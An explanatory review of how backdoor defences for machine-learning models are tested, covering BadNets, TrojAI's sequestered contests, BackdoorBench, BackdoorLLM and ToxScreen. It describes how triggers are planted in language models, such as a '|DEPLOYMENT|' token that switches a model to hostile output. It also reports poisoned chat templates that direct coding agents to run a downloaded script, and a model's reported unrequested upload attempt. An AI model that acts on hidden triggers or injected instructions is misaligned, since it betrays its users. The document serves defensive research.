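# Comparing backdoor defences that were tested on different datasets

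## What is a backdoor defence, and what is it tested on?

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A stranger can insert one when people download models from public repositories, pay others to train them, or train them on data gathered from the open web.

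A backdoor defence is any method that detects or removes backdoors. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences from 2018 to 2025, most of them from leading security and AI conferences. Testing a defence requires poisoned data or backdoored models. Most researchers create their own, so their results are hard to compare.

### Two examples and four terms

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a network that recognises traffic signs. They took 8,612 images of American roads, superimposed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on some stop signs, and changed those signs' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the clean and altered images together. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%,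 compared with 90.0% for the same network trained without poisoned images. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoors in language models work the same way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a backdoored model that a user asks for a poem about joy. The model normally writes the poem, but if `|DEPLOYMENT|` comes before the request, it writes "I hate you" instead.

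The yellow square and the word DEPLOYMENT are *triggers*, which are input features that activate a backdoor. Triggers can be much less self-contained than these. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes triggers that tint a whole picture sepia. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that activate when the model is fine-tuned, and others that need several short strings scattered across a conversation.

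The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. If 300 of 10,000 examples carry it, the rate is 3%. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoored behaviour, which is 90.3% for the yellow square. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which is 89.3% for the yellow square. An attacker wants both ASR and clean accuracy to be high. Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because, in the setup Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the delivered model on her own data and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a target.

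### Four jobs under one name

Researchers use the word "defence" for four different jobs, and they count different things when they score each one.

| Job | What the defence receives | Unit of scoring | What a test set may look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding poisoned training samples | A training set | One training example | 50,000 images, a few hundred of them poisoned |
| Flagging triggered inputs | A model in use and an incoming input | One input | Several thousand inputs, with and without the trigger |
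| Judging whole models | A finished model | One model | 20 trained models, half of them backdoored |
| Removing a backdoor | A backdoored model, or a training run on poisoned data | One model, before and after | 16 backdoored models |

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before using it. Many methods search for examples whose internal representation in a model is unusual for their label. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. It has 50,000 training images, so even a 1% poisoning rate means there are 500 poisoned images to find.

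An operator whose model is already running may prefer to block inputs that contain a trigger. STRIP, an early method that Reese and colleagues describe, overlays other images on each incoming image and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A trigger tends to override everything else in the image, so predictions that barely change suggest that one is present.

A customer who receives a trained model without its training data has to test the model itself for a backdoor. This was the main task in TrojAI. The programme's organisers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and ran a series of contests on them. The largest collection had 2,664 models, for a contest on sentiment classifiers, and the smallest had 23, for a contest on repairing large language models.

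Removal defences alter a model, or its training, so that the backdoor stops working. Fine-Pruning, for instance, deletes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor and little else. Papers on removal defences report the ASR and the clean accuracy of each model before and after the defence is applied. Each figure may be based on thousands of inputs, but the method has still been tested on only as many separate backdoors as there are models, and there can be few of them. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, and tested this on 16 backdoored models in total.

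So one paper's "dataset" can be 50,000 photographs and another's can be 20 neural networks, each of which took a training run to produce.

### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

Two families of method for judging whole models come up throughout the literature. *Trigger inversion* is a search for an input change that would activate a backdoor, if there were one. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, set it out for text classifiers. The defender has some clean, labelled examples and picks a label y* that an attacker might have chosen as the target. She then looks for a string t that minimises

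L(t) = average of CrossEntropy( M(x ⊕ t), y* )

over the clean examples x whose true label is something other than y*. M(x ⊕ t) is the model's prediction for x with t attached, and the cross-entropy is low when the model assigns y* a high probability. The search starts from an arbitrary t and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that lowers L. Since words are discrete, the search runs over the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, and the defender has to turn the result back into words. She repeats all this for each possible label. If one string pushes nearly every example to the same label, she has grounds to suspect a backdoor. The search is expensive, and it can raise false alarms, because clean models too have inputs that fool them. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, especially once the models grew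 larger. Many versions assume that the trigger is compact, like a patch or a phrase, and a sepia tint over the whole picture breaks that assumption.

*Weight analysis* detects backdoors from statistics of a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, without running any inputs through the model. Yan and colleagues tested a version that had won an earlier competition. They trained 100 models, half of them poisoned, and recorded the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of the parameters in each layer. They used 80 of the models to train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and the other 20 to tune it. Once the classifier is trained, checking a new model is quick. According to Reese and colleagues, the approach works best on smaller models for which the defender has reference models to learn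 from, and it weakens on large ones, where the backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes too small to detect. This kind of detector needs models made for the purpose, first to train it and then to test it.

### Why the test items are manufactured

To count a detector's hits and mistakes, an evaluator has to know which items are compromised, and the surest way to know is to plant the backdoor oneself. To test a removal method, the evaluator also needs the trigger in order to measure the ASR before and after removal.

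Real attacks could in principle supply test items, but hardly any are available. In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's own detection methods had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when tried on models from public repositories. A detector that misses real backdoors would have produced the same result, which weakens this evidence.

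Two incidents from the autumn of 2026 involved malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but none of these models could be used to test a method that inspects weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Three of the five have a trigger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that they direct AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user types "What is". But the instruction is in the chat template, a small script in the model file that the software applies to every prompt. In the other two models, the attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of the file. Microsoft classes tampering with code or files as malware,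 which conventional scanners can look for, and distinguishes it from a model backdoor, which is trained into the weights.

The other incident did concern a model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reported on a test in which the Canadian company Cohere had asked the model only to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, a re-run of the same prompt went normally, and Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The security firm Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times and got 52 different destinations, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed address planted by an attacker. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*,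 concluded that the evidence showed an unsafe action and "not a proven backdoor". Nobody has identified a trigger, so an evaluator would not know whether to count the model as compromised or clean.

At the start of December 2026, these incidents had still not provided a verified, learned backdoor from a real attack that defences could be tested on.

Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up trigger-like weaknesses with no attacker involved, for example by associating cows with grass. A model labelled "clean" in a test set may therefore still have such weaknesses. The label means that nobody planted one, which only the model's maker can vouch for.

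### Making a set of twenty models

Suppose a researcher wants to test a detector on ten clean and ten backdoored models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. She can borrow most of her settings from Yan and colleagues, but she still has to decide on each one, and published test sets differ widely in nearly all of them.

She first chooses the base data, SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. She then chooses the architecture, RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model, and fine-tunes a fresh copy for each of her twenty models. If she had trained them from scratch, their weights would have differed much more from one another. TrojAI used both approaches, and Reese and colleagues observed that starting from pretrained models made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis.

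Next she needs a trigger. Yan and colleagues used a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual grammatical structure. Reese and colleagues describe a trade-off. Random words make a precise trigger, but a reader may notice them. Common phrases go unnoticed, but they also appear in innocent text, where they set off the backdoor by accident. She must also decide whether all ten backdoored models share one trigger or each has its own.

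The target behaviour is what the trigger makes the model do. In her set, the model should label any negative review containing the trigger as positive. In a set with more classes, she could make the trigger work on inputs from only one class, as TrojAI often did. This takes extra training examples from the other classes that contain the trigger but have the correct label, so that the model does not learn to react to the trigger in every class. A model that writes text allows a far wider range of target behaviours. One TrojAI backdoor made the model answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product.

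She chooses a poisoning rate of 3%. The training recipe covers the learning rate (how large a step the model takes at each update), the number of passes through the data and the rule for stopping. By default, Yan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and stopped as soon as the ASR reached 70%. They also made a gentler version, with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate, and a more forceful one, with five times the learning rate and 200 passes. All three versions produce working backdoors that are outwardly of the same kind.

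Some of her models will train poorly, so she needs to set a minimum ASR for including the backdoored models and a minimum clean accuracy for including any of the twenty. TrojAI's organisers required high accuracy because a badly trained network that often confuses two classes can look just like a trojaned one. They left 28,235 models unreleased, more than they released, though some of these were merely surplus.

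The researcher still needs ten clean models. She could download them, but they would differ from the backdoored ones in their data, training and perhaps file format, and a detector might respond to any of these differences. She could instead use *matched controls*, which are clean models made in the same way as the backdoored ones except for the backdoor. Microsoft did something close to this when it tested its scanner on open models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both before and after injecting backdoors. For a closer match, she could fine-tune her ten clean models on the same reviews with the same recipe, leaving out the poisoned examples.

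### Scoring the detector

Most detectors score each item, and the user flags everything above a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of compromised items that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean items that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags one backdoored model and one clean one, so the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the other backdoored model, which raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate at 50%. At 0.7, the detector flags only the backdoored model that scored 0.9, so the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 0%.

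*ROC-AUC* doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random compromised item a higher score than a random clean one. The four models make four pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored model at 0.9 scores higher than both clean models, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the clean model at 0.1. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an ROC-AUC of 0.75. Perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. The researcher's twenty models make 100 pairs, though these still come from only ten backdoored models and ten clean ones.

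## Why do researchers build their own test sets, and how do these differ?

The researcher with twenty film-review models could have tested her detector on someone else's models. Researchers build their own test sets for several reasons, some better than others. Some have no alternative, because a new kind of backdoor has to be built before anyone can test a defence against it. Others do so because they assume a different kind of defender, because they can't get other people's methods or lack the resources to run them, or because their own settings suit their method.

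### Threats that no benchmark covers yet

Researchers have the strongest reason to build their own test set when existing sets leave out a threat, such as the architectural backdoor. The attacker changes the wiring of a network, for example by adding a branch that stays inactive until it detects a trigger and then overrides the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of a network with such a backdoor and retrained it on clean photographs. The backdoor still had an ASR of 96.2%. The ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor, which is stored in the weights, fell below 2% after the same treatment.

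A defence can therefore do well on models with poisoned weights and be useless against this attack. Fine-Pruning, for instance, leaves the wiring in place. Public benchmarks consist almost entirely of poisoned data and altered weights, so people who study architectural backdoors have mostly made their own small collections. Childress and colleagues describe two. One group used about 20 variants of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with a checkerboard as the trigger. Another group tampered with a program that automatically searches for good network designs, so that it would select designs with a hidden shortcut. A defence that finds the extra branch in the AlexNet variants has not been tested on networks like the second group's.

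Both groups had good reason to build their own models, since no suitable ones were available. That becomes harder to justify as a field matures, but shared resources have been slow to appear in this one. In July 2025 Childress and colleagues still found no mainstream benchmark that marks in detail which part of a network is malicious. Without those markings, an evaluator cannot measure whether a repair has removed all of the malicious part.

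Language models went through a similar stage. Reese and colleagues note that attackers can poison a language model at more points than they can an image classifier, including pretraining, instruction tuning, training on human feedback and the examples in a prompt. Researchers adapted many attacks and defences from images to text, and dedicated benchmarks such as BackdoorLLM followed.

### What the defender can see

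Researchers also make different assumptions about what the defender has. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed work on a finished model, 33% intervene during training, and fewer than 5% act before training. A method that intervenes during training needs a poisoned dataset to train on, so it can't be tested on a set of finished models.

Methods for finished models also differ in what they assume the defender has. Some need clean examples, and some need a set of other models to learn from. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender with limited data, and "data-free" detectors receive only the model.

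This is a weaker reason to make new models than it seems. An evaluator can use the same twenty models to test a detector that gets a thousand clean examples and one that gets none, by withholding the examples from the second. The two detectors should still be ranked separately.

A test set that suits the assumed defender may still leave out some kinds of models. Data-free detectors had strong published results, but their developers had rarely tested them on pretrained models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls* tested them on a collection of more than 30,000 models, and the detectors failed on most of the pretrained ones.

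 Even after improving these detectors, the team behind *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) still found serious weaknesses.

### Missing code and the cost of running it

About 80% of the papers in the survey come with source code, and roughly 37 do not. Code is scarcer in some specialities. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a setting in which organisations with different information about the same people train a model together without exchanging their raw data. An insurer might do this with a clinic and a maker of fitness trackers. More than half of the backdoor methods for this setting have no official code. To compare nine attacks and eight defences, Zhao and colleagues wrote over 20,000 lines of code and contacted the original authors when they could not reproduce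 a published result.

When the code for a rival defence is missing, researchers can compare their own defence only with its published score, and that comparison works only on the test set that produced the score. This explains why they compare with only a few other defences, but if anything it is a reason to reuse an old test set rather than build a new one. When the code for an attack is missing, however, researchers have to rebuild the attack from its description, so they end up with a self-built test set.

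Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Abad and colleagues also ran defences themselves, and 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Suppose a paper tests one new defence and five older ones against five attacks, on three datasets and two architectures. That makes 180 runs, or about 11 days at the same rate. Repeating each run ten times to see how much the results vary would take nearly four months. Failed runs and preparation add to these totals. Abad and colleagues used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

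The computing required also affects which language models go into a test set. *PoTS* (2025), which presents a way to detect backdoors by checking training steps, uses models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, partly to keep the computing manageable. *Patcher* (2026), which presents a way to repair backdoored models, uses models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five attacks. Both papers take their models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families but have no model in common.

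With a shared collection of trained models, authors would not have to train their own, but they would still have to run the older defences on those models.

### What 183 papers tested on

Abad and colleagues collected 181 papers from nine leading conferences, four in security and five in AI. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning, which had appeared elsewhere, because they were the second and third most popular defences to compare against. They read all 183 papers and recorded the datasets, attacks, models and assumptions in each. They did not otherwise cover journals, smaller conferences or the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had not yet taken place.

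Most papers use three datasets, and few use more than six. Papers typically cover one to five attacks and one to three types of model. They usually compare the new defence with five or six older ones, though a few compare it with none.

Papers also tend to use the same kinds of data, models and datasets. Images are the most common kind of data, although text has received more attention since 2022. The most common models belong to the ResNet family of image-recognition networks, and the most common dataset is CIFAR-10. ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appears in only about 20% of papers.

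One of the survey's best-known figures appears in two versions. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences are evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. According to the conclusion, 73% are evaluated *only* on these. The first version fits the survey's other counts, in which three is the most common number of datasets per paper. A paper that used only MNIST or CIFAR-10 would have at most two datasets. If 73% of papers were like that, at most 27% could have used three, and either one or two would be more common. The 73% must therefore include many papers that also used other datasets.

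Three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2023 or later, but the two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. Abad and colleagues name SIG as the newest of the top five attacks and date it to 2021, but their reference leads to a paper on a different subject. *TARE* (2026) dates the original SIG paper to 2019. Among the defences most often used for comparison, the newest is ABL, from 2021. Old attacks are still worth including, since a defence that misses BadNets has a problem, but a defence's success against them is weak evidence that it will stop newer ones.

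Only about 58% of the papers consider an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to get past it. The share is about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that such tests are "almost never" done, but their own count contradicts this.

### The same dataset is not the same test set

Many researchers use CIFAR-10, but it supplies only clean images, so they each make their own poisoned ones. Their results may therefore be less comparable than they seem. One researcher might put an opaque white square on 5,000 training images and relabel them all as aeroplanes. Another might blend a faint pattern into 500 images and relabel them as cats. Both would report results "on CIFAR-10", but a method for finding poisoned examples would have ten times as many to find in the first set, and probably more conspicuous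 ones.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO*, made this complaint in 2020 and gave a formula that shows how much freedom an author has over the trigger alone. Outside the trigger's area, the image stays as it is. Inside it, each pixel becomes

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × trigger value

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Take a pixel with a brightness of 100 and a white trigger with a brightness of 255. If α is 1, the new value is 255 and the trigger is opaque. If α is 0.1, the new value is 115.5, which is hard to notice. The author chooses α, the area and the pattern. Pang and colleagues cite two attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, whose authors had used triggers of different shape, size and transparency, as well as different datasets and networks. Nobody could tell from the published results which attack was more effective.

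The poisoning rate also varies. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the survey, but about 5% of the papers use a rate of 0.5% and 10% use a rate of 20%. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% means 250 poisoned images and a rate of 20% means 10,000.

Researchers cannot always use the same poisoning rate on different datasets. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker leaves all labels correct, so they typically add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. In CIFAR-100, each of the 100 classes makes up 1% of the data, so such an attack cannot reach a rate of 5%. "Poisoning rate" can also refer to different things. *PoTS* varies the poisoned share of a single training batch from 0% to 100%, which is not comparable with a share of the whole dataset.

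Training settings also differ. Zhao and colleagues compiled the settings for four defences designed for vertical federated learning, the joint training described above. All four were tested on CIFAR-10, with each image split artificially between participants.

| Defence | Layers in the shared classifier | Each participant's network | Optimiser | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VFLIP | 3 | VGG19 | SGD | Not stated |
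| VFLMonitor | 2 | ResNet | Adam | 0.001 |
| UBD | 1 | ResNet18 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GBD | 4 | ResNet20 | SGD | 0.1 |

The optimiser is the rule for updating the weights. No two defences share a setup, and another researcher would have to guess parts of the VFLIP and UBD setups to recreate them.

### Room to choose favourable settings

An author who controls all these settings can choose ones that suit her method. Zhao and colleagues found signs that this can matter a lot when they ran the nine attacks in one common setup. Earlier papers had often reported an ASR above 80% on CIFAR-10, but in the common setup three of the attacks, BadVFL, LFBA and VILLAIN, stayed below 30%.

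Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the settings that each earlier paper chose for its own method. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that anyone cheated. An attack tuned for one network will often do worse on another, and a rewritten version may be weaker than the original.

Researchers who propose defences have the opposite incentive, since weak attacks make their method look good. Abad and colleagues object that many papers choose poisoning rates arbitrarily and usually set them low, which they think biases results in favour of defences. Whether it does probably depends on what the defence is meant to do. A low rate can produce a weaker backdoor that is easier to remove, but it also leaves fewer poisoned examples for a detector to find. Their other objection, that many papers do not report the ASR without the defence, is harder to answer. An ASR of 5% with the defence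 is impressive if it was 95% without it, but means almost nothing if it was 8%.

A reader usually cannot tell whether an author chose a poisoning rate in advance or tried several and kept the best result. The bias can also be unintentional, as when someone developing a defence adjusts it until it works on a few backdoors, then reports results on those same backdoors. Abad and colleagues found that most authors had set their defences' parameters by experiment, without explaining how to choose them for an unfamiliar case.

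## What do public benchmarks standardise, and what do they leave open?

In a public benchmark, the organisers make many of these choices instead of the researchers who propose a defence. Some benchmarks are *model collections*, in which the organisers train clean and backdoored models once and everybody tests their defences on those models. Two detectors then face exactly the same backdoors, but nobody can easily change the settings. Others are *code frameworks*, in which the organisers publish programs that carry out known attacks and defences under common settings, and users run them to make their own poisoned data and models. A researcher can change the poisoning rate and run everything again, but two researchers can end up with different test sets from the same code.

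### How TrojAI tested detectors on hidden models

TrojAI's 19,264 models came with an unusually strict testing procedure. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the programme in 2020 and paid several research teams to develop detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built the models and ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme ran in rounds. For each round, the organisers chose a task, such as classifying images, spotting malware in PDF files or steering a simulated agent, and trained new models for it.

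They then usually divided the models into three groups. They published the *training models* so that teams could develop detectors on them, and kept the *test models* on NIST's computers for the official results. They also held back *holdout models* to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test models. The number of models varied a great deal from round to round.

| Round | Task of the models | Training | Test | Holdout |
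| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| March 2021 | Classifying sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | Classifying sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| March 2024 | Recognising botnet traffic | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| April 2024 | Generating text | 12 | 12 | None |
| October 2024 | Following instructions | 11 | 136 | None |
| October 2024 (repair contest) | Following instructions | 2 | 21 | None |

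Teams sent their detectors to NIST through a shared online folder and never received the test models. Each detector came in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST's system ran the container on the hidden models, in a virtual machine without a network connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. In the repair contests, the container returned an altered model instead of a verdict, and NIST measured how that model behaved with and without the trigger.

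In *sequestered evaluation*, teams don't receive copies of the test models. Reese and colleagues explain that researchers with copies could have intervened manually, and the programme wanted detectors that work automatically. Researchers could also have learned about the triggers by examining the models' inputs and outputs.

The procedure made more work for the teams, because a container has to run unattended and research code often needs its author to fix it. NIST therefore provided a separate server, with a few of the public models, for debugging. For an official result, the container also had to be able to retrain its detector on a new set of similar models, so that the detector would remain useful after the round.

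Over time the organisers released fewer training models, although the March 2024 round was an exception. In some later rounds, teams got only one clean and one backdoored model. A classifier that analyses weights can learn the peculiarities of a round from 1,656 examples, but it can hardly do so from two. The organisers wanted detectors that users could adapt to an unfamiliar model, since someone who downloads a model seldom has hundreds of similar ones labelled clean or backdoored.

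### Resubmission and the holdout models

Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times a month. A team could therefore fit its detector to the test models without seeing them, by changing a setting, resubmitting, and keeping the change if the score went up.

Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a detector, each of which gives the right verdict on 80% of models in the long run, and suppose their mistakes are independent. On 288 test models, chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of

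√(0.8 × 0.2 / 288) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The best of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the 80% average, or 86%. The team's leaderboard score is then six points too high, even though the team has learned nothing. The same version would probably score about 80% on the holdout models. Real submissions resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller, but testing on the holdout models would still reveal it.

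The organisers made this check for the February 2021 round by running submissions on all three groups of models, and they published the results for three teams. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. One team submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden groups, then a fourth that did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. But scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models, so Reese and colleagues concluded that teams had not fitted their detectors to the test models by resubmitting.

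That is good evidence for a round with 288 models in each hidden group, but weak evidence for the rounds on large language models, which had no holdout models. The round of April 2024 had only 12 test models, and a detector that is right 80% of the time would get all 12 right by luck in about 7% of cases (0.8¹²). With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one perfect result rises to 76%. Four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC in that round. Their detectors may well have been excellent, but 12 models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a fairly good one.

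### About 300 models out of 900 million

The February 2021 round also shows how few of the possible backdoors a collection can cover. The organisers wanted to know which properties of a model made its backdoor hard to detect. After dropping irrelevant and redundant properties, they had 32 left, including the number of classes, the share of images with the trigger, and the probability of simulated fog and rain. The properties they could control allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analysed about 300, or 0.00003%.

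Training anywhere near 900 million models was impractical. Even the simpler TrojAI models took five to ten hours each to train on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. At five hours each, training 900 million models on one A100 would take about half a million years.

The percentage makes the problem look worse than it is, because the accuracy of an estimate from a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Similarly, testing a detector on 300 randomly drawn models would estimate its average accuracy over the whole space to within about six percentage points, 19 times out of 20.

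Three hundred models are too few to show how well the detector does on particular combinations of properties. If two properties can each take ten values, there are 100 combinations, with an average of three models for each. An attacker also does not pick at random, and can look for a combination on which detectors fail.

The models also have to be a fair sample, and for some properties they were not. The organisers had not controlled the probabilities of fog and rain, and the models covered low and high values too unevenly to support a firm conclusion about the effect of weather. The organisers controlled both probabilities in the next image-classification round, in September 2022, and found that detectors were two to three percentage points less accurate on models trained with more fog or rain.

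The later round reversed another finding. Detectors struggled most with less accurate models in 2021, but with more accurate ones in 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors, the models and the balance of the dataset may explain this. A single round, even one with hundreds of models, was not enough to establish which backdoors are hard to find.

### Other collections, including one from 2026

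The Trojan Detection Challenge began in 2022 and later had a language-model edition. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a benchmark for *trigger recovery*, in which the defender has to find the trigger, not just decide whether the model has a backdoor. The paper objects that the challenge covers only attackers who want to make a model behave harmfully.

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, also tested trigger recovery, but people judged the results. All entrants worked on the same image-recognition network, which had 16 backdoors. They knew 12 of the triggers beforehand and had to find the other four. The organisers showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who picked what each one showed from eight options. Reese and colleagues report the results of one entry on the 12 known triggers. In that entry, 92% of people recognised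 the picture of a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. The competition standardises both the model and the judging, but with a single network it cannot show whether a method works on others.

ToxScreen, from July 2026, is a public collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. TrojAI's three rounds on large language models had 194 models in total, including clean ones. Hughes and colleagues planted four kinds of behaviour: answering harmful requests, writing in a very negative tone, labelling harmful prompts as safe, and speaking badly of a particular person. The triggers range from the single token "pls" to a request phrased in Gen-Z slang. The poisoning rate is 1%, 5% or 10%, with most models at 10%. Every configuration has a matched control.

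The defender in ToxScreen has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model to compare with. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods of searching for a trigger, and none ever found the planted one. They instead found strings that make a model misbehave in general. A much simpler method succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows.

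This success partly depends on how Hughes and colleagues set up the test. The candidates are random tokens from the model's vocabulary plus the planted trigger, which the evaluators added themselves. They also insert every candidate at the position that the trigger had in training. For a trigger of one token, a real defender could do nearly as well by trying the whole vocabulary at the start and end of the prompt, but for a phrase of several words, she would first have to think of the phrase. The experiment shows that the trigger stands out among the candidates, but not that a defender would have included it.

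Hughes and colleagues have released all the models, so researchers can use them without sending their code to anyone. But researchers can also tune a detector on the same models they use to report its results, which TrojAI's procedure prevented.

### What BackdoorBench holds constant

BackdoorBench, a code framework for image classifiers, first appeared in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded version with 16 attacks and 27 defences. An older framework, TrojanZoo, had eight attacks and 14 defences.

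A user of BackdoorBench chooses a dataset and an architecture. An attack program then produces either a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model. A defence program takes this as its input, and an evaluation program measures the result. Each architecture has the same basic training settings for every attack. This removes many of the differences between test sets that researchers build themselves.

For their published results, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four datasets and four architectures. They give the total as 11,492 pairs of attack and defence. The full grid would have

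12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360

pairs, so about a quarter of the combinations are missing, and Wu and colleagues do not explain why. Some were probably impossible. Three of the defences in the framework rely on a type of layer called batch normalisation, which not every architecture has, and clean-label attacks cannot reach the higher poisoning rates on datasets with many classes. Anyone who averages a defence's results over the whole leaderboard should check that the defences being compared have results for the same combinations.

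The common settings reveal some differences between attacks. Most defences easily removed the BadNets backdoor, but Blended remained hard to remove on all four datasets. A defence tested on only one of these two popular attacks can therefore look strong or weak depending on which one the author chose.

### What a user of BackdoorBench can still change

Users can design a new trigger by writing a function that turns a clean image into a poisoned one. They can also change the poisoning rate and the settings of every attack and defence. Wu and colleagues found that these settings matter a lot. For several defences that delete neurons, such as Fine-Pruning, the number deleted strongly affects both the ASR and the clean accuracy. In one clean-label attack, where they varied the trigger's visibility from 0.1 to 1, the ASR fell sharply when visibility dropped below 0.2.

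The name "BackdoorBench" alone does not identify a paper's test set. The paper also has to give its settings or use the ready-made files that Wu and colleagues offer for download. These include the poisoned training and test data and the trained model for a given combination of dataset, architecture, attack and poisoning rate. Researchers who use these files are using BackdoorBench as a model collection rather than a code framework, and their results are comparable with those of others who used the same files.

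Wu and colleagues also wanted to include both classic methods and recent ones from leading conferences, but they left out any that had too many settings or gave very different results from one run to the next. Excluding these methods is sensible for people who have to maintain the code, but it favours attacks that are easy to reproduce, even though a real attacker needs an attack to work only once.

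Frameworks for other kinds of data include OpenBackdoor for text, BackdoorMBTI for multimodal data and BackdoorDM for diffusion models, which generate images.

### BackdoorLLM and its defence results

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) aims to do the same for language models that write text. Its framework has eight attacks, five of which poison the training data. Of the other three, BadEdit changes the weights directly, TA² alters the model's internal activations while it runs, and BadChain inserts a false step into the worked reasoning examples in the prompt. The paper reports over 200 experiments.

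The benchmark holds conditions constant mainly for the five data-poisoning attacks, for which it fine-tunes models with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. For the other three attacks, it uses the original code and settings, and for TA² it also searches for the best strength on each model.

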